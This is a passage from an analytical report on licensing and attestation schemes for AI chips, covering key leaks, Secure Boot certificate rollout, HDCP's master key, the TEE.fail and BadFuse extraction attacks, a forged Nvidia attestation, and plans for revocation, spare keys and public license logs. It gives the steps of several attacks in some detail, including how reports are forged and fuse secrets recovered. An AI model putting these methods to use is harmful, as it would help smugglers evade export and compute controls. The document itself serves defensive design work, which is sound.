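Microsoft also held the certificates back from each PC until it had enough evidence that the update would work there. The first group of "high confidence" devices got them through the regular monthly update in January 2026, according to its timeline (Microsoft (2026)). Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026) reported that by June the group included the vast majority of supported PCs. The caution was sensible, because earlier in the year a faulty firmware update from HP had left some PCs repeatedly prompting users for the recovery key to their encrypted disks.

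The largest group of PCs left without the new certificates was probably those running Windows 10. Microsoft had ended ordinary support for it, so only PCs enrolled in its extended support program would get them. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Secure Boot replacements could be bad news for Windows 10 users* cites figures from the web analytics company Statcounter that put Windows 10 at 36% of Windows use in January 2026. It is unclear how many of those PCs were enrolled. Supported PCs could also miss the update if a company's firewall blocked the diagnostic data Microsoft used to judge whether they were ready. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* states that customers are ultimately responsible for the update.

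Microsoft didn't finish distributing the new Secure Boot certificates by the first deadline. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reported in July that a "meaningful number" of devices still lacked them, and that Microsoft would keep installing them over the coming months. *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, describes distribution as still under way after the last certificate expired in October. Microsoft does not seem to have published a count of the PCs that didn't receive the new certificates.

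The expiry dates passed without mass failures because PCs with the old certificates still start and receive ordinary Windows updates. But they no longer get new protections for the startup process, including additions to the list of forbidden software. Microsoft uses that list to block old programs that have valid signatures but known security holes, like those the BlackLotus malware used to get around Secure Boot. A PC without the new certificates also has to keep trusting the expired ones to start, so if somebody stole the 2011 Windows key, it would accept whatever the thief signed.

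### What changes when the machine is an AI chip

The firmware check on an AI chip resembles Boot Guard more than Secure Boot, because it starts with a public key or hash that the factory fixes in the chip. If the firmware signing key leaked, the chipmaker could not make chips already in use reject firmware signed with it, unless it had built in a spare key. CERT/CC's warning about the Clevo leak describes an attacker who must first get write access to the machine's firmware storage. The owner of an AI chip already has that access, and may be the one trying to escape licensing.

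Attestation might still expose an owner who installed forged firmware, because the firmware's hash would not match any official release. This works only if code running below the forged firmware computes the hash and protects the key that signs the report, and only if the owner lets the chip send the report.

A chipmaker could avoid its own version of PKfail quite cheaply by reading the fused hash from finished chips and comparing it with a list of approved production keys. It would have to do this before selling a batch, because a test key in a fuse is permanent.

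The licensor's public key is easier to replace, at least in Petrie's firmware design, though not in his security blocks. A chipmaker would have some advantages over Microsoft in making the change. It would need to test a few models instead of millions of configurations, and it would know who bought most of the chips. Each chip is also valuable enough that the maker could send an engineer if an update failed.

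The licensor could also enforce a deadline by announcing a date after which it would stop signing licenses with the old key. Any chip without the new public key would then halt when its last license ran out. Microsoft let unprepared PCs keep starting, which did it little harm in the short run. A licensor enforcing a deadline, however, would have to be willing to shut down a paying customer's data center over a late update, and customers would want firm evidence beforehand that the update was safe.

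That deadline is useful for a planned change but much less so after a theft. An owner with forged licenses can ignore it and keep the old firmware, so the chip continues to accept licenses signed with the stolen key. As honest owners updated, the chips left on the old key would increasingly be the ones the scheme was meant to control. If 99% of a million chips received the new key, that would be a better result than Microsoft's, but the remaining 10,000 would be enough for the secret project that Petrie's security blocks are designed to stop.

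## Secrets extracted from the chips themselves

In the earlier cases, keys leaked from companies' networks and files. An AI chip's owner can also try to extract the secrets inside the chip, working in private for as long as necessary. What the owner gains depends on the design. Some products keep the same secret in every device, so one extraction compromises all of them, while others give each device its own secret. A device that only checks signatures needs just a public key, which a thief can't use to forge them.

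### HDCP and its master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on its way from a disc player or computer to a screen, to stop people from recording a perfect copy from the cable. Intel developed it, and an Intel subsidiary supplies manufacturers with keys. A player sends protected video only to a device that proves it has genuine keys.

In the original version, each device has a public identifier of 40 bits, exactly 20 of which are ones, and 40 secret numbers. Intel's subsidiary computes the secret numbers from a master key, which is a symmetric 40-by-40 table of numbers. It adds up the columns of the table at the positions where the identifier has a one. If *M* is the table and *v* the identifier, the device's secret numbers are *k* = *Mv*. (All the sums keep only the last 56 bits.)

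When player A is connected to screen B, the two exchange identifiers. Each adds up its own secret numbers at the positions where the other's identifier has a one. A gets *v*_B · *Mv*_A and B gets *v*_A · *Mv*_B, which are equal because the table *M* is symmetric. Two devices can therefore compute the same secret value using only addition, even if they have never been connected before.

Addition is also the weakness. If one identifier is a sum or difference of others, its secret numbers are the same sum or difference of theirs. Take identifiers with only four positions, two of them ones:

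1100 + 0011 − 1010 = 0101

Someone who had the secret numbers of the three devices on the left could add the first two sets and subtract the third to get the secret numbers of device 0101, without access to that device. With 40 positions, an attacker needs the keys of about 40 devices whose identifiers are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Those keys give 40 equations for the 40 unknowns in each row of the master table, and solving them yields keys for every device that exists or could exist.

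Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and three other cryptographers described this attack in 2001. In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online anonymously, and Intel confirmed within days that it worked. Nobody has established whether the key leaked from Intel's side or was computed from extracted device keys.

HDCP's revocation system put lists of identifiers on new discs and in broadcasts, and players had to refuse any device listed. This was a reasonable defense against a pirate who had copied the keys of one television. Once the master key was public, however, a pirate could give every unit a new identifier or copy that of a popular television, which could not be blocked without cutting off its legitimate owners. Intel could only threaten lawsuits and argue that using the key would require making special hardware. In 2011 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used the key on an off-the-shelf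 circuit board costing about 200 euros.

HDCP devices each had different keys, but someone who extracted the keys from enough devices could compute the keys of the rest. A factory can prevent this by giving each chip an independent random number as its secret, or by deriving each secret from a master secret with a one-way function. The second method still requires protecting the master secret.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

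On Intel's server processors, the counterparts to AMD's SEV-SNP are SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Each processor with these features has its own device key, certified by Intel, and uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports.

Both companies' memory encryption has a known weakness. If the processor writes the same value to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted values are identical. Someone watching the connection between processor and memory can't read the data directly, but can see when a value recurs, and recurring values can reveal a key while the processor is using it. Early versions of SGX used stronger encryption that hid these repeats, but they protected no more than a few hundred megabytes. Servers can need to protect terabytes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how chipmakers gave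 up resistance to physical attack to keep overhead low at that scale.

Two sets of attacks exploited this in the fall of 2025. WireTap, announced on 30 September, extracted a signing key from Intel servers that use DDR4, an older type of memory. The attack took less than $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on this technology. With the stolen key, the researchers joined the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret protecting its users' data.

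Four weeks later, in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did the same to current servers, which use DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. One version fits in a briefcase. The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a server's owner has. Estimates of how long it takes range from three minutes to about 15, after which the attacker can remove the equipment permanently.

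The researchers attacked Intel machines with the highest trust status, "UpToDate", which is supposed to mean that a machine has every security fix. They extracted a device key and used it to sign a report with a nonsensical description of the software. Intel's standard check still accepted the report at the highest level. Because the key works on any computer, even a machine with another maker's processor can be passed off as that Intel server.

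On AMD's newest processors, the team extracted signing keys belonging to a customer's software but did not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

### How Nvidia's check passed

TEE.fail also defeated Confidential Computing, the protected mode on Nvidia's AI chips, without extracting anything from the chips. This mode works only when the AI chip is paired with a host processor that has similar protection. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads, identifies the host processor as the trust anchor, so a customer has to trust the host's report before trusting the Nvidia chip.

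The researchers forged the host's report with the key they had extracted from an Intel processor. For the Nvidia report, they presented a genuine attestation report from a chip in a different computer as their own. This worked because Nvidia's report wasn't tied to the virtual machine using the chip. They ran two applications this way, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed Nvidia's check while running without any protection.

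An H100's main memory is inside the same package as its processor, so there is no memory slot to insert the equipment into, and the result does not show that somebody can read the device key out of an H100 for $1,000. The result is still relevant to chip licensing, because a regulator might want a data center to prove which chips did a piece of work. A genuine report shows only that a genuine chip exists somewhere, unless the report is tied to the work that the chip is supposed to have done.

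### An attacker the chipmakers exclude

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update could fix the memory encryption in current processors.

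Nvidia gave a milder reply in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), saying that physical controls, combined with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its chips. Goodin also found that Nvidia had claimed its protected mode guards against "anyone with physical access to the servers."

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is defensible for a hospital renting a server from Google. The hospital wants protection from software bugs and prying administrators, and it can rely on Google's guards to keep intruders out of the building. Asad and colleagues argue that the 2025 attacks confirm this exclusion is right, but they add that AMD has begun to narrow it. AMD's firmware now checks at startup for one kind of memory tampering and includes the result in the attestation report.

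A chip licensor is in a much worse position than the hospital, because the licensor wants to check on the company that controls the building. Intel and AMD exclude attackers with physical access from their threat models, but those attackers matter most for a smuggled chip. A regulator that adopted a chipmaker's existing attestation system, which was designed for another purpose, would have to request physical resistance separately and pay for it. Intel told Goodin that full protection of memory would involve "significant trade-offs" in cost.

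The researchers' suggested remedies are also hard to apply to AI chip licensing. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a processor is in a secure location, or accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in one. *Physical integrity* describes a planned Intel feature that would let a cloud company sign a statement that it has custody of a particular machine. A licensor might reasonably accept such a statement from a large cloud company that it inspects. For everyone else the remedy is circular, because a remote location check on an AI chip depends on the device key being safe.

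### BadFuse

Extracting a chip's secrets doesn't always require physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to recover the secret at the bottom of AMD's key hierarchy, the one in the fuses, from a Milan processor. Their attacker controls everything a server administrator controls, including the firmware stored on the motherboard, but never opens the case.

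The attack combines two flaws. AMD had mentioned the older one briefly in a 2021 security bulletin. Milan's startup code checks the signature on encrypted firmware before decrypting it, and never checks the decrypted result. The key that protects the decryption is identical in every Milan processor. Anyone who has that key can make a file with a genuine AMD signature decrypt into something AMD never wrote.

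AMD couldn't repair startup code in read-only memory, and Milan doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling the old firmware. AMD therefore relied on its versioned keys. A chip that starts the vulnerable firmware gets only that version's attestation key, so an attacker could take over the chip's security processor, but every report would still show firmware from 2021. This was a good solution as long as the secret in the fuses stayed hidden.

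BadFuse, the flaw that Shen and Qin found, exposes that secret. AMD had blocked later software from reading the relevant fuses, but not from burning more of them. The researchers found two ways to exploit this. One was to burn fuses and check whether the chip's derived key changed, which revealed the secret one bit at a time. The other used an undocumented slot for a custom root key. When they burned the hash of their own public key into the slot, the chip trusted that key ahead of AMD's. Either way, they could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hadn't released. AMD had designed error checks that might have caught the altered fuses, but had left the checks turned off.

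Researchers had extracted the same secret in 2021 by disturbing the processor's power supply. BadFuse matters more for a scheme with many chips because a software attack is easier to repeat than laboratory work. The bit-by-bit method needs up to 256 restarts. If each takes five minutes, the attack takes up to about 21 hours per chip, but an attacker could run it across a whole data center at the same time without anyone present.

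AMD responded to BadFuse on 29 April 2026, saying its internal expert didn't believe any action was necessary because an attacker must first exploit the older flaw, which AMD had already disclosed. That isn't very convincing, because the older flaw is permanent on Milan and AMD's answer to it depended on the secret that BadFuse extracts. AMD published a notice about the older flaw after asking the researchers to keep it confidential until 12 May. The notice advises owners to reinstall official firmware if they suspect tampering, which helps an honest owner who bought a compromised server but doesn't stop owners from tampering with their own servers.

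The damage has limits. Each extraction yields only one chip's secret. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs close the older flaw by checking the decrypted firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan.

### What an extracted device key is worth

An owner who extracts an AI chip's device key could load the key onto an ordinary computer in an approved building and run the smuggled chip abroad on genuine licenses. Looking for duplicate identifiers wouldn't expose this, because only the computer would respond to checks.

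The device key can't sign licenses, though, so the owner still depends on the licensor. Once an inspector finds a computer where a chip should be, the licensor can refuse the next license, and the smuggled chip will stop working. An owner with a copy of the licensing key could sign new licenses and keep the chip running after the inspection.

Extracting keys at scale is laborious but feasible. If an AI chip had a weakness as easy to exploit as the one in TEE.fail, and each extraction took 15 minutes, 10,000 chips would take 2,500 hours. Ten technicians working eight-hour days would finish in about a month. The chips would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of labor wouldn't deter an attacker.

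The choice of design determines what an owner can do after reading everything stored in one chip:

| What the chip stores | Can the owner use it to make licenses? | Can the owner use it to fake the chip's location? |
|---|---|---|
| A license secret shared by all chips | Yes, for every chip | No, unless the chip also proves its identity with it |
| A license secret unique to the chip | Yes, for that chip | No, unless the chip also proves its identity with it |
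| A device key | No | Yes, for that chip |
| The licensor's public key | No | No |

Two of Petrie's alternative security blocks, one with a secret 256-bit key and the other with 10,000 secret bits, belong in the table's second row, provided the factory gives every chip different secrets. If the factory reused secrets to simplify production, an attacker who extracted them from one chip could unlock the rest.

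A chip doesn't need a secret to check someone else's signature, but it does need something an impostor lacks to prove its own identity. Licensing therefore doesn't require secrets on the chip, but location checks do, at least in the form Congress is considering.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes replacing the stored key with a physical fingerprint. Different parts of a graphics chip take slightly different times to reach its memory, and the pattern barely changed over six hours at full load. It distinguished two Nvidia chips with 100% accuracy, but they were different models. A regulator would need to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work for that case. They argue that a proxy in an approved building couldn't reproduce the pattern of a chip elsewhere. But an owner can measure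 a chip before shipping it, and could presumably have the proxy send back the recorded measurements. Alpay and Alpay offer the method for cooperative hosts and don't claim that it is tamper-proof.

### Attacking a chip that has no secrets

Petrie's main design, which spreads thousands of license-checking blocks across a chip, stores only the licensor's public key. An owner could photograph every layer of the chip and publish the key, but still couldn't sign a license. The random numbers that each block generates aren't secret either, since the owner has to send them to the licensor. The owner's remaining option is to interfere with the check itself, and AMD's processors show how a check can fail while the signing key stays safe.

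In February 2025, Google disclosed that an insecure hash in the signature check had let it forge AMD microcode, according to a timeline of such flaws on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Such a check is secure only if nobody can find a different message with the same hash. AMD computed the hash with AES-CMAC, which prevents this only if the attacker doesn't know its key. Every processor needs that key to compute the hash, so a system that was supposed to depend on a public key also depended on a shared secret. AMD used an example key from NIST, but even a random key would have left the whole product line open to forged microcode once somebody extracted it from one chip.

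Google's demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, without using AMD's signing key. The attack required administrator-level control of the machine, which an owner has. AMD issued new microcode and firmware with higher version numbers, so that an attestation report would show whether a machine had them.

This demonstration is relevant to licensing because Petrie's security blocks depend on random numbers. A block whose generator always returned 4 would accept the same license forever. Microcode or firmware couldn't cause this in Petrie's design, since the generator is part of the block's circuits, but someone with physical access might try. Many hardware random number generators amplify electrical noise, and extreme cold or an abnormal supply voltage can make some of them predictable. The blocks would need to test their generators' output and stop working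 if it repeated.

An attacker could also cut or add connections inside the chip, so that a block registers every license as valid or never reduces its allowance. Laboratories do this with a focused ion beam, one spot at a time. With 10,000 blocks on a chip and 10,000 chips to unlock, the attacker would need to make up to 100 million edits, and one mistake could ruin a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

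Having so many blocks may help less against a disturbance that reaches all of them at once. In the 2021 attack on AMD, researchers made the security processor skip a signature check by briefly altering the supply voltage at the right moment. An AI chip's blocks might share a power supply, and if they check licenses at the same time, one well-timed disturbance could affect thousands of them. For the attack to work, each block would have to wrongly accept the license, and the ordinary circuits beside the blocks would have to survive. A designer could make this harder by having each block wait a random time and then check the signature twice. Nobody has built the blocks yet, so nobody has tested how much such precautions would help.

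The owner would have to repeat such an attack on every chip, and often after every restart, but could sell the technique. A technique that needed only a cheap device attached to the power supply would spread much faster than one that required a laboratory.

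## Limiting and repairing a key compromise across a fleet of chips

Suppose a licensor is responsible for a million chips, smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them to a secret project, and someone steals the licensing key. Proposals for chip licensing tend to concentrate on preventing such a theft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, names license forgery as a major enforcement risk and calls for secure key management. Many other signing keys have leaked, so a licensor should also plan how to respond if its own key is stolen.

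### What the thief can do

The only unreasonable allowance Petrie mentions in the firmware design is a negative one. If the allowance field is 64 bits long, a thief could set it to about 9.2 × 10^18 cycles, enough to run a 1.75 GHz chip for 167 years. The chip would lose the rest of that allowance whenever it lost power, so the thief would probably send each customer a bundle of licenses with increasing numbers, one for each expected restart. The customer would then never need to contact the thief again.

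With Petrie's security blocks, the thief has to sign for fresh random numbers after every restart, and also twice a day if the forged licenses last only as long as genuine ones. At that rate, ten thousand chips with a thousand blocks each would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 231 per second, which one ordinary server can manage. The thief can keep this up for the life of the chips.

### The revocation dilemma

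Revocation depends on a message reaching the verifier. It works poorly even when the verifier's owner would welcome the message. For example, Stuxnet's drivers kept loading after Verisign revoked their certificates. The owners of the 10,000 diverted chips would instead do everything they could to block the message.

Under the firmware design, the chipmaker could release firmware with a new public key, and the licensor could stop signing with the old key. Any of the 990,000 legitimately held chips that hadn't installed the new firmware would halt within 6.6 days, when its last license ran out. The diverted chips would stay on the old firmware and run on forged licenses. The licensor could instead keep signing with the old key while owners updated at their own pace. No honest owner would lose work, but every chip that hadn't updated would remain worth smuggling, and an owner who wanted some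 unlicensed computing would have a reason to delay the update.

With security blocks, the choice is worse because nobody can give the chips a new public key. If the licensor stopped using the stolen key, it would permanently disable 990,000 legitimate chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, and only the diverted chips would still work. The licensor would therefore keep using the stolen key and wait for the chips to become obsolete. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that this takes 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches, at least for frontier AI development.

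In a paper on adding a small processor to AI hardware to enforce rules that authorized parties can update, Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback that would soften the dilemma. Nobody could revoke this minimal set of rules, but a chip running under it would be slower. If the fallback ran at 20% of full speed, withdrawing a stolen key would slow honest data centers for a few days instead of stopping them. But diverted chips would also run at 20% without a license, so 50,000 of them could do the work of 10,000 licensed chips. Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could patch a security hole in the fallback without the owners' cooperation.

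### Caps and short licenses

A cap on the allowance, fixed in the chip or its firmware, would prevent the 167-year license. Petrie's papers don't specify a cap, but the obvious place for one is the check that the allowance is reasonable. With a cap of 10^15 cycles, a forged license would last 6.6 days, the same as a genuine one. In the firmware design, a cap alone would achieve little, because the thief could send each customer 276 files to cover five years. It would achieve more with security blocks, because the thief would have to keep a signing service running and stay in touch with every customer, and investigators could look for that activity.

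Short genuine licenses are a good way to enforce ordinary firmware updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license state a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware stops until its owner updates it. An owner with three-month licenses could ignore an update for up to three months, and one with daily licenses for only a day. This fails against someone with the licensing key, who can write any version number into a forged license.

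Frequent licenses are also awkward for data centers that keep their chips off the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing licenses in through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that nothing can get out through it. Security blocks would need a second link to send out their random numbers. Petrie estimates this data at about 10 kilobytes and concedes that sending it may worry owners who fear leaks.

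### Separate keys for batches

Giving each batch of chips its own key, as Petrie describes, is the main published way to limit the damage from a stolen key. But 100 batches are too few for a million chips, because one stolen key would still free 10,000 chips from licensing, enough for the secret project.

The keys also have to be stored in different places. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) warn in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that keys stored together "have the security properties of a single key." A licensor would be tempted to store them together, since it would need all 100 every day, but then one break-in could expose all one million chips.

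Running systems on separate infrastructure has limited a compromise in practice. In May 2020 an intruder used a flaw in Salt, a program for managing many servers at once, to get into the servers behind one of the certificate authority DigiCert's certificate logs (public records of the certificates that authorities issue). The intruder could have taken that log's signing key. Rowley (2020) reported in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that DigiCert's other logs were unaffected because they ran on separate infrastructure.

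However, more storage sites give thieves more places to rob. The table assumes that thieves have the same chance of emptying each site in a given year, and that success at one site doesn't make success at another more likely. The two rates are invented for illustration.

| How the licensor stores the keys to a million chips | Break-ins needed to free 10,000 chips | Yearly chance that thieves free 10,000, at 1% per site | The same, at 0.1% per site |
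|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 keys at one site | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 keys at 100 sites | 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 keys at 1,000 sites | 10 | 54% | About 1 in 10 million |

Spreading 100 keys over 100 sites protects the fleet as a whole, but makes it far more likely that someone frees 10,000 chips. A thousand keys do much better if every site is very secure, but hardly any better if the sites are mediocre. The table slightly overstates the risk for larger numbers of keys, because it counts thefts by different thieves together and ignores what the licensor would learn from the first theft. Even so, nobody is likely to run 1,000 high-security sites that can all sign licenses around the clock.

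Mixing the batches before sale would be a cheaper improvement, though Petrie's papers don't discuss it. If each batch were a production run sold to one buyer, a smuggler's 10,000 chips might all share one key. If the factory instead assigned keys at random, a stolen key would unlock only about 100 of any 10,000 diverted chips. A smuggler would have to find the whole batch among the million to get 10,000 chips that the key unlocked.

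Batch keys also complicate manufacturing. Petrie builds the public key into the circuit layout, so each batch would need at least one different mask, the stencil that prints a layer of the chip. Writing the key into each chip after manufacture would be easier, but Petrie prefers the fixed layout because it reduces the risk that someone loads the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

### Spare keys

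Spare public keys would let a licensor replace a stolen key without updating any firmware. Neither of Petrie's papers describes them, so this is an untested extension of the designs. Each chip would leave the factory with, say, ten public keys and start by using key 1. The private keys for the other nine would be kept offline, stored separately from one another and from the private key in use. Ten elliptic-curve public keys take up about 5,000 bits, a modest addition to a security block of 40,000 transistors.

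The difficult part is deciding what should trigger a chip's switch to a new key. If a message signed with key 1 could do it, the thief could send one too. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing online identities, describes how a thief can sign a change to the thief's own key before the owner notices the theft. Its solution, pre-rotation, is for the owner to commit to the next key in advance, so that no other key can replace the current one.

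The Linux distribution Fedora had no such arrangement in August 2008, when someone broke into the server that signed its software. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the key the intruder might have stolen. An intruder with that key could have sent users their own replacement key the same way.

A valid license signed with key 2 could trigger a chip's switch from key 1. The chip would burn a fuse that permanently retired key 1, confirm that the fuse had burned, and only then grant the new allowance. The licensor would sign each chip's next license with key 2. At the usual rate of signing, all 990,000 honest chips would switch within 6.6 days without having to stop. Microsoft's Secure Boot change took years partly because the new certificates weren't already in the machines. Shorter licenses would speed up the switch but leave less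 time to fix a problem before chips began to halt.

The owners of the 10,000 diverted chips would never load a license signed with key 2, so those chips would go on accepting key 1. But the fuse would keep later smuggling from adding to the problem, because a chip that an honest owner had switched to key 2 couldn't run on the thief's licenses if someone smuggled it a year later. Petrie's one-way version counter has the same effect in the firmware design, because a chip that has installed the new firmware and advanced its counter can't go back to firmware that accepts signatures from the stolen key.

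Security blocks in the main design have no permanent memory, so each would need a few antifuses, which a high voltage can write once. Petrie notes that an attacker may be able to disable the voltage source, so the block should check that the write succeeded before it does any work. The factory should also fill every spare key slot, because Shen and Qin were able to write their own key into an empty root key slot on AMD's Milan processors.

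### Keys that retire themselves

Samuel and colleagues distinguish explicit revocation, in which someone tells a device to stop trusting a key, from implicit revocation, in which trust ends automatically, for example after a key has signed a set number of times. Explicit revocation fails if an attacker can block the message, which they call a freeze attack. A smuggler can do this by disconnecting their own chips from the network.

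Implicit revocation does work on a diverted chip. For example, limiting each key to a range of 55 license numbers would give a thief only about a year of running time per chip. This also requires the cap on running time per license, because without it a single license could outlast the hardware. Neither of Petrie's papers combines the range and the cap, but one of the alternative security blocks would suit the idea because it keeps a license counter in about 2,000 antifuse bits, enough for daily licenses over five years.

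With 14 licenses per key, a thief could keep 10,000 chips running for at most about three months, instead of a year. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them working at 40% of that rate for 92 days would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A thief who stole the key just after a key change could therefore still enable one large training run.

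### Deciding to replace a key

The licensor should settle in advance who can order an emergency key change and how much evidence they need, because it may never get proof that a key was stolen. In the DigiCert case, Rowley thought it unlikely that the intruder had requested the log's key, since the intruder was openly running other services on the machines and didn't seem to know the key was there. But DigiCert couldn't rule it out, so it treated the key as stolen.

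A licensor could reasonably replace a key on suspicion alone if it could move every legitimate chip to a new one in a week without stopping any. If the chips had no spare keys, it would want to be much more certain that the key was compromised, because revoking it would disable the whole fleet.

If the thief also took the spare keys, the chips would have no trustworthy keys left. Samuel and colleagues point out that once an attacker has a system's root keys, nobody can reliably replace them without another trusted channel. For an AI chip, that would probably mean sending an engineer to the data center or replacing the chip.

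### Noticing that the key is gone

These repairs can start only once the licensor learns that the key was stolen, and forged licenses used offline leave no trace in its records. Even Microsoft, which ran the servers that accepted the forged tokens, learned of the attack only when a customer warned it, and it had no logs of the key's theft.

The licensor would know which chips had stopped requesting licenses, but chips also stop when they break or are put in storage. If 3% of a million chips stopped for these reasons each year, 10,000 diverted chips could go unnoticed among those 30,000. Requiring owners to hand in broken chips would narrow the search.

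An inspection or an attestation report could also expose a forgery by revealing the chip's own record of used licenses, but that evidence is reliable only if the chip itself is secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the track record of hardware security features as mixed at best, with several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets got around leading companies' protections.

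Even if the licensor obtained a forged license, it might struggle to prove the forgery, because the signature would be valid and the data center could insist that the licensor had issued it. Petrie and Aarne note that showing that a key's owner did *not* sign something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key, and a stolen copy could not provide that evidence.

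### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate authorities faced a similar problem after the breach of DigiNotar, where an intruder created hundreds of false certificates and nobody could produce a full list. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the second version of Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities enter their certificates in public logs that anyone can submit to. A log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and browsers can refuse a certificate that arrives without one. Website owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

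Each log is a Merkle tree. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains, which it signs. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that one of eight entries is in the tree, the log supplies only three hashes: one for the neighboring entry, one for the neighboring pair, and one for the other four entries. The checker combines these with the entry's own hash and compares the result with the signed root. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, so the log can't delete an entry without being detected.

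The proofs stay short as the log grows. A million chips on 6.6-day licenses would use about 276 million licenses in five years, and proving that one of them was in the log would take at most 29 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

### A license that has to be in a public log

Laurie and colleagues write that a log of this kind could hold any form of binary data. Small devices already exist that refuse to start firmware without a proof that it is in a log, and they can check the proof offline. Extending the idea to chip licenses is again a sketch, not part of Petrie's designs:

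1. The licensor signs a license and submits it to the log.
2. The log adds the license, signs the new root hash, and returns the root with a proof.
3. The owner delivers the license, the proof and the signed root to the chip, on a memory stick if necessary.
4. The chip checks the licensor's signature, computes the root from the license and the proof, and checks the log's signature on that root.
5. The licensor compares every new entry in the log with its own record. Any license that it doesn't recognize is a forgery.

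A thief with only the licensing key would have to publish each forged license in a log before a chip would accept it. In the firmware design, the log entry would contain the chip's identifier, so the licensor could look up who had bought the chip. A license for a security block contains only the response to a random number, so the entry would reveal the theft but not which chip the license was for. Logging every block's license would also require 2 billion entries a day, compared with 2 million if one entry covered a whole chip.

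Laurie and colleagues stress that a log detects bad certificates but doesn't prevent them. A licensing log could also block bad licenses, because chips would repeatedly need new proofs from it. Once the licensor discovered the theft and moved legitimate chips to a spare key, the log could reject anything signed with the old key. The diverted chips would stop after using up the licenses already in the log, without an update or their owners' cooperation. Of all the remedies, this comes closest to resolving the revocation dilemma. A thief could still log a large bundle of licenses before anyone noticed, so the cap and the number range would remain necessary.

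Somebody also has to check the log. Certificate Transparency works partly because Google has a strong reason to look for false certificates issued in its name. But the company named in a forged chip license is the one cheating, so the licensor, or perhaps rival companies and governments, would have to look for forgeries. Chip owners might object to a public log that showed how many chips they were running. Publishing only a hash of each license would hide this, but then an unfamiliar entry would no longer show which chip it was for.

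### The log's key

Someone could also steal the key that the log uses to sign its roots. A thief with both that key and the licensing key could build a private tree containing forged licenses, sign its root, and show it only to the diverted chips. The public log would still look normal. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show different versions of itself to different people, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

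One defense is to add witnesses, independent organizations that sign a log's root after checking that the new tree only adds to the old one. A chip could require signatures from three witnesses out of five. The thief would then need five private keys: the licensing key, the log's key and those of three witnesses. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that witnesses make sure everyone sees the same log but can't judge whether its entries are legitimate. The licensor would still have to check the entries. The chip would have to store seven public keys instead of one, and each would need spares too. If three witnesses lost their keys or closed down, every legitimately used chip would stop.

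The DigiCert break-in showed how a system can survive the loss of a log it depends on. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explained that Google's Chrome browser already required timestamps from more than one log, so that no single failure would be catastrophic. Chrome kept counting the DigiCert log's older timestamps in existing certificates, as long as each certificate also had one from a log still in good standing. Removing the log outright would have made millions of certificates fail.

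Chrome announced on 6 May that the change would take effect on 19 May. Google could do this because it can change the rules in browsers that people have already installed. A designer who builds a chip's checks into its circuits would have to include the alternative before the first sale, for example by making the chip accept proofs from any two of three logs.

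## How a licensing key could be guarded and split

Spare keys, caps and public logs limit what a thief can do with a stolen licensing key, but each works only if the thief doesn't also have some other key. So the licensor still has to keep at least a few keys secret for the life of the chips.

### Who would come after the key

The secret billion-dollar project in Petrie's hardware paper could probably bribe officials for less than it would cost to tamper with thousands of chips. If any three officials could sign licenses together, paying them $10 million each would use 3% of the project's budget and unlock every chip that accepts the key.

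Petrie's more ambitious case is a hostile state, which may be involved in designing or manufacturing the chips and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. An intelligence service can also threaten people, get agents hired by the licensor, or tamper with an HSM before delivery.

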